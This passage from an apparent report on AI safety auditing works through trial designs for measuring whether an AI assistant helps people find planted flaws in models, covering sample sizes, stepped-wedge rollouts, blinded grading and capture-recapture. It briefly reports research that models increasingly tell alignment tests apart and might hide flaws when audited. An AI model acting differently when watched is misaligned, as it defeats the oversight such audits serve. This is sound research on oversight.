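Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353 flaws per group. A flaw counts once for each auditor who looks for it, so the company does not need to invent 706 different flaws. But if it reuses only a few, the study's findings may hold only for those flaws.

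The formula assumes that every search is independent, but a good auditor will tend to do well on many flaws. If each auditor looks for 20 flaws and the correlation between one auditor's results is 0.05, the company has to multiply the 353 flaws per group by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.95. That gives about 688 flaws, or about 35 auditors, per group. Under the guidelines' stricter significance level of 0.005, it would need about 59 auditors per group.

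These figures are for a trial that randomises auditors. The company could instead toss a coin for each audit or for each team.

| Unit randomised | Auditors needed in total | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audit (each auditor does about half with AI) | about 34 | Habits formed with AI carry over to audits without it |
| Auditor | about 70 | Colleagues in different groups share tips and findings |
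| Team of five | about 210 | Few organisations have enough teams |

The first row assumes that the assistant helps all auditors about equally, and the last row assumes that results within a team are as correlated as results from a single auditor. Randomising audits requires the fewest people because each auditor serves as their own comparison.

Despite this saving, randomising single decisions can give a biased answer when people adapt to a tool, as Wang and Baiocchi (2026) show in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that auditors catch 60% of flaws before they have ever used the assistant and 70% the first time they use it. After months of use, they catch 66% with it, because they have started to check less, and 58% without it. In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, the immediate effect is +10 points and the habituation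 effect is −4, so the lasting benefit is 6 points. The skilling effect, which is the change in unaided work, is −2. A trial that randomly decided whether these experienced users had the assistant for each audit would compare 66% with 58% and estimate a benefit of 8 points rather than 6.

The colonoscopy studies raised the same concern about doctors who used AI on some days but not others. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI and other algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour. Their design separates the effects by giving some people the tool throughout, giving others no access, and having the rest gain or lose it at random times. This design needs more people, and some of them must work the whole time without the tool.

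Randomising auditors is probably the best compromise for the company's first trial. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a similar trial in which Penda, a clinic operator, randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to an AI tool that checked their decisions. The first month was for learning the tool and fixing problems. Observers found that slow systems often delayed the AI's feedback, which earlier testing had not revealed. Without such an initial period, a study could make a useful assistant look ineffective because its feedback arrived late.

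### Registration, blinded grading and frozen versions

Before the first audit, the company should register its plan with a date that outsiders can check. The plan should define what counts as a catch, such as a report that identifies both the behaviour and its trigger, and say how the company will treat unfinished audits. If auditors abandon the hardest models when they have no AI, leaving out those audits would make unaided work look better than it was. The company could count them as misses instead. The main analysis should compare the groups as the coin flip assigned them, even if some auditors with the assistant never opened it.

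Registration lets readers tell planned analyses from later ones, and the company can still explore its data. The company can also register predictions. METR found predictions a very useful reference point in the biology trial because they showed how far the result departed from what experts expected. If publishing the plan would reveal how the company hides flaws, the company could show those details only to outside reviewers. Paskov and colleagues recommend this kind of tiered access for sensitive studies.

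Graders must then decide whether each report describes the planted flaw. Suppose the flaw is a bias towards one bank and an auditor writes that the model "gives odd financial advice". A grader who expects the assistant to help may be more likely to count this as correct if the auditor used the assistant. Graders should therefore not know which group produced a report. The guidelines recommend removing identifying details, shuffling the reports, using graders with no other role in the study, and checking that they agree.

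Blinding the graders is difficult because AI-assisted reports may be longer and more polished. To reduce these differences, the company could have auditors enter each finding on a short standard form. After grading, it could ask the graders to guess which reports came from the AI group. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. Using an AI grader would not solve the problem, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) warns that AI judges may favour models similar to themselves.

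The company also has to freeze the assistant, including its model, instructions, tools and safety filters, and use the same versions of the audited models throughout the study. A company that runs its own models can do this itself, but one that buys access needs the provider's agreement. Freezing makes the result easier to interpret, but the assistant may be outdated by the time the study ends.

Finally, the company has to keep the comparison group from using AI. The specialists proposed restricted laptops, separate schedules for the two groups, and an "amnesty" at the end, when people can admit they used AI. An amnesty costs almost nothing, but the company would learn of any AI use only after the audits were over.

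### Rolling the assistant out in random order

Even a good result would come from auditors who knew they were in a study and had a full day for each model, so the company should repeat the test at full scale, with its ordinary workload and with new flaws planted by different people. The guidelines cite evidence that effects in repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences are typically less than half as large as in the originals.

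By then, few auditors may agree to work without AI permanently, as METR found with programmers. But a company rarely gives a new tool to everyone on the same day, and a stepped-wedge trial uses that delay. All teams start without the tool and receive it in random order until everyone has it.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
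| Group B | No AI | No AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Group C | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
| Group D | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI |

Teams still waiting for AI access serve as the comparison group, and no team has to go without AI permanently. The company can keep planting flaws in a few of the models that teams audit each month.

Most audits without AI happen early and most audits with AI happen late, so an improvement over time can look like an effect of the assistant. Suppose the assistant has no effect, but every team's catch rate rises from 60% in month 1 to 68% in month 5 because the company improves its training. Averaged over the whole table, the catch rate is 62% for audits without AI and 66% for audits with AI, so the assistant seems to add four percentage points. Comparing teams within the same month correctly shows no effect. A review cited in *Proceedings of the First International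 Conference on Stepped Wedge Trial Design* (2016) found that 67% of published stepped-wedge trials did not adjust for such trends.

Months 1 and 5 allow no comparison, because nobody has the assistant in month 1 and everybody has it in month 5. *Randomization inference for stepped-wedge designs with noncompliance* (2025) points out that drawing causal conclusions about those periods requires further assumptions.

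Changing the model during the rollout makes this worse. If the company upgrades the assistant at the start of month 4, only group D can show how auditors would have done without the new version, and a month later no group can. Group A's results might improve because of the upgrade or because its auditors have had two months of practice. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025) explain in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary* that the traditional analysis assumes an immediate and constant effect. It can be severely misleading if the effect grows or shrinks with use. Statisticians have paid less attention to effects that change with the calendar, as they would after an upgrade.

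The company could keep the rollout short and use the same version of the assistant until the rollout ends. If the company cannot wait that long to upgrade, it could also give the upgrade to teams in random order, although this would compare the new version with the old one rather than with no AI.

A stepped-wedge trial can also miss the harm from overloading reviewers, described earlier. If all teams share the same reviewers, results get worse for teams both with and without the assistant, so comparing them does not reveal the harm. The company would have to give each group its own reviewers or track how carefully reviewers check reports as more teams get the assistant.

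### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Planted flaws measure only how well auditors find planted flaws. For natural flaws, the company can use capture–recapture, a method from ecology. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) recounts that Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate the number of fish migrating into the Limfjord, a Danish waterway. Software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection.

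Suppose that two auditors examine the same model separately. The first finds 30 flaws, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second auditor therefore found 18 of the first auditor's 30, or 60%. If that auditor finds 60% of all flaws, the 24 they found suggest a total of 40:

total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the auditors found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different flaws, so about 4 remain.

This works only if finding a flaw is no more likely for one auditor when the other has found it. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, give the relationship in terms of an odds ratio α, which is 1 when the two searches are independent:

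missed by both = α × (found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both

In the example this is α × 12 × 6 / 18, or 4α. If the auditors share blind spots and α is 3, they have missed 12 flaws instead of 4. The two lists would be the same either way, so the company can't work out α from them.

If some flaws are harder to find than others, the method will underestimate how many remain, even when the auditors work independently. Suppose that a model has 40 easy flaws and 10 hard ones, and each auditor finds 80% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones. On average, the method would estimate that about 2 flaws remain, when about 10 do. But if the auditors divide the model between them, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be much too high.

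Copies of one AI model are therefore especially poor choices for the two auditors, and using different models may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula for correlated studies given earlier, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make mistakes that are more alike. Neither paper tested audits, but a company would be wise to pair an AI auditor with a person, or to use two people who work in different ways.

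Software engineers disagree about whether two inspectors are enough for capture-recapture estimates. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* finds that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four, and that it substantially underestimates the remaining faults. El-Emam and Laitenberger are more positive because they judge the method by whether it leads to the right decision about a second inspection. In their example, inspectors find 20 of 30 faults and the organisation requires them to find at least 57%. An estimate of 24 total faults is 20% too low, but the inspection passes with either total. Their example is less reassuring for safety work, where a single remaining flaw may matter more than the percentage found. A high estimate of remaining flaws is a good reason to audit again, but a low one is weak evidence that the model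 is safe.

### Alternatives to a full trial

After its second trial of programmers had problems, METR listed six other ways to measure the effect of AI. The table applies them to the company's audits.

| Design | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive experiment, perhaps with higher pay | More auditors accept working without AI | Too short to show how habits change |
| Randomising people instead of tasks | Auditors can't hold back single audits they would hate to do without AI | Keen AI users may not join, and the trial needs more people |
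| Fixed tasks | Everyone faces the same flaws | The tasks may not resemble the company's real audits |
| Records of ordinary work | Nobody has to give up AI | There is no comparison group |
| Questionnaires and time diaries | Cheap and quick | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | Easy to repeat for each new model | They don't show how much the AI helps people |

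Fixed tasks work better for studying audits than for studying programming, because finding a planted flaw is already a fixed task with a known answer. The company's first trial uses fixed tasks and randomises people.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested other ways to make trials cheaper. Several organisations could share a library of tasks, which would spread the cost but might let the planted flaws leak into training data. AI agents could try out the trial before people do to reveal broken tasks, although the agents may not behave as people would. Analysts could also adjust the results for people who dropped out or broke the rules. This can reduce a bias, but only if the company recorded what caused it.

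### Cost, speed and the missing true outcome

A trial like this would cost about $1.7 million in auditors' time, excluding the cost of building the flawed models. This assumes 70 auditors who are paid $150 an hour and spend a day looking for each of 20 planted flaws, or 1,400 working days in total. The biology trial cost slightly more, but METR notes that LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark, cost an estimated $2.9 million. METR argues that people who can run such trials are scarcer than money. Few companies have 70 skilled auditors, so several might have to run the trial together. Once they have recruited participants, testing a second assistant should cost much less than testing the first.

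Speed is a harder problem. The Center for Global Development observes that a trial can take two years or longer, and by then the AI model it tested may no longer be available. METR proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on every model still predict what people can do. If necessary, a trial could run continuously, with new participants joining as new models appear.

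METR limits this proposal to decisions that a company can largely reverse. The company could stop using a bad assistant after six months and tighten the safeguards on models it still controls, but it could not recall a model whose weights it had published after a faulty audit. Before publishing weights, it would need either to have the evidence already or to audit the model without relying on the assistant.

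Results from the group working without AI also stay useful for longer than any estimate about one assistant. The biology trial showed how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. An audit trial would likewise show how many planted flaws people catch unaided.

The most serious objection is that no design can count natural flaws that nobody finds, so the true outcome is unknown. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones because of how models behave under test. METR's *Notes* describes research from November 2026 in which recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because an environment looked fake. A model that recognises an audit might hide a natural flaw, while a planted one would still be visible. The company can compare its results on planted flaws with capture–recapture estimates and with flaws that users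 report after release. These methods have different weaknesses, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence than any one alone, but all three could miss a flaw that appears only in rare conditions.

### What cheaper evidence can rule out

A company that can't run the full trial can still use a smaller one to test claims of large gains. Suppose auditors look for 40 planted flaws with the assistant and another 40 without it, and catch 24 of each set. If the results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −21 to +21 points. This rules out a rise from 60% to 90%, at least for flaws of this kind, but not the ten-point rise the company cares about, or a ten-point fall.

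Running the assistant by itself takes even fewer resources. If it finds none of 20 hard flaws, its true success rate on such flaws is probably below 14%. It might still help a person find them, for example by writing test code, but the company should not use it in place of an auditor.

Experts can also review a small sample of work that has already scored well. METR asked software project maintainers to review AI-written code that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests, and they would have rejected roughly half of it. The company could do the same with audits that its automatic grader marked as correct. If experts reject half of those, the grader's scores are too high. The company can run this check in days, without recruiting a comparison group.
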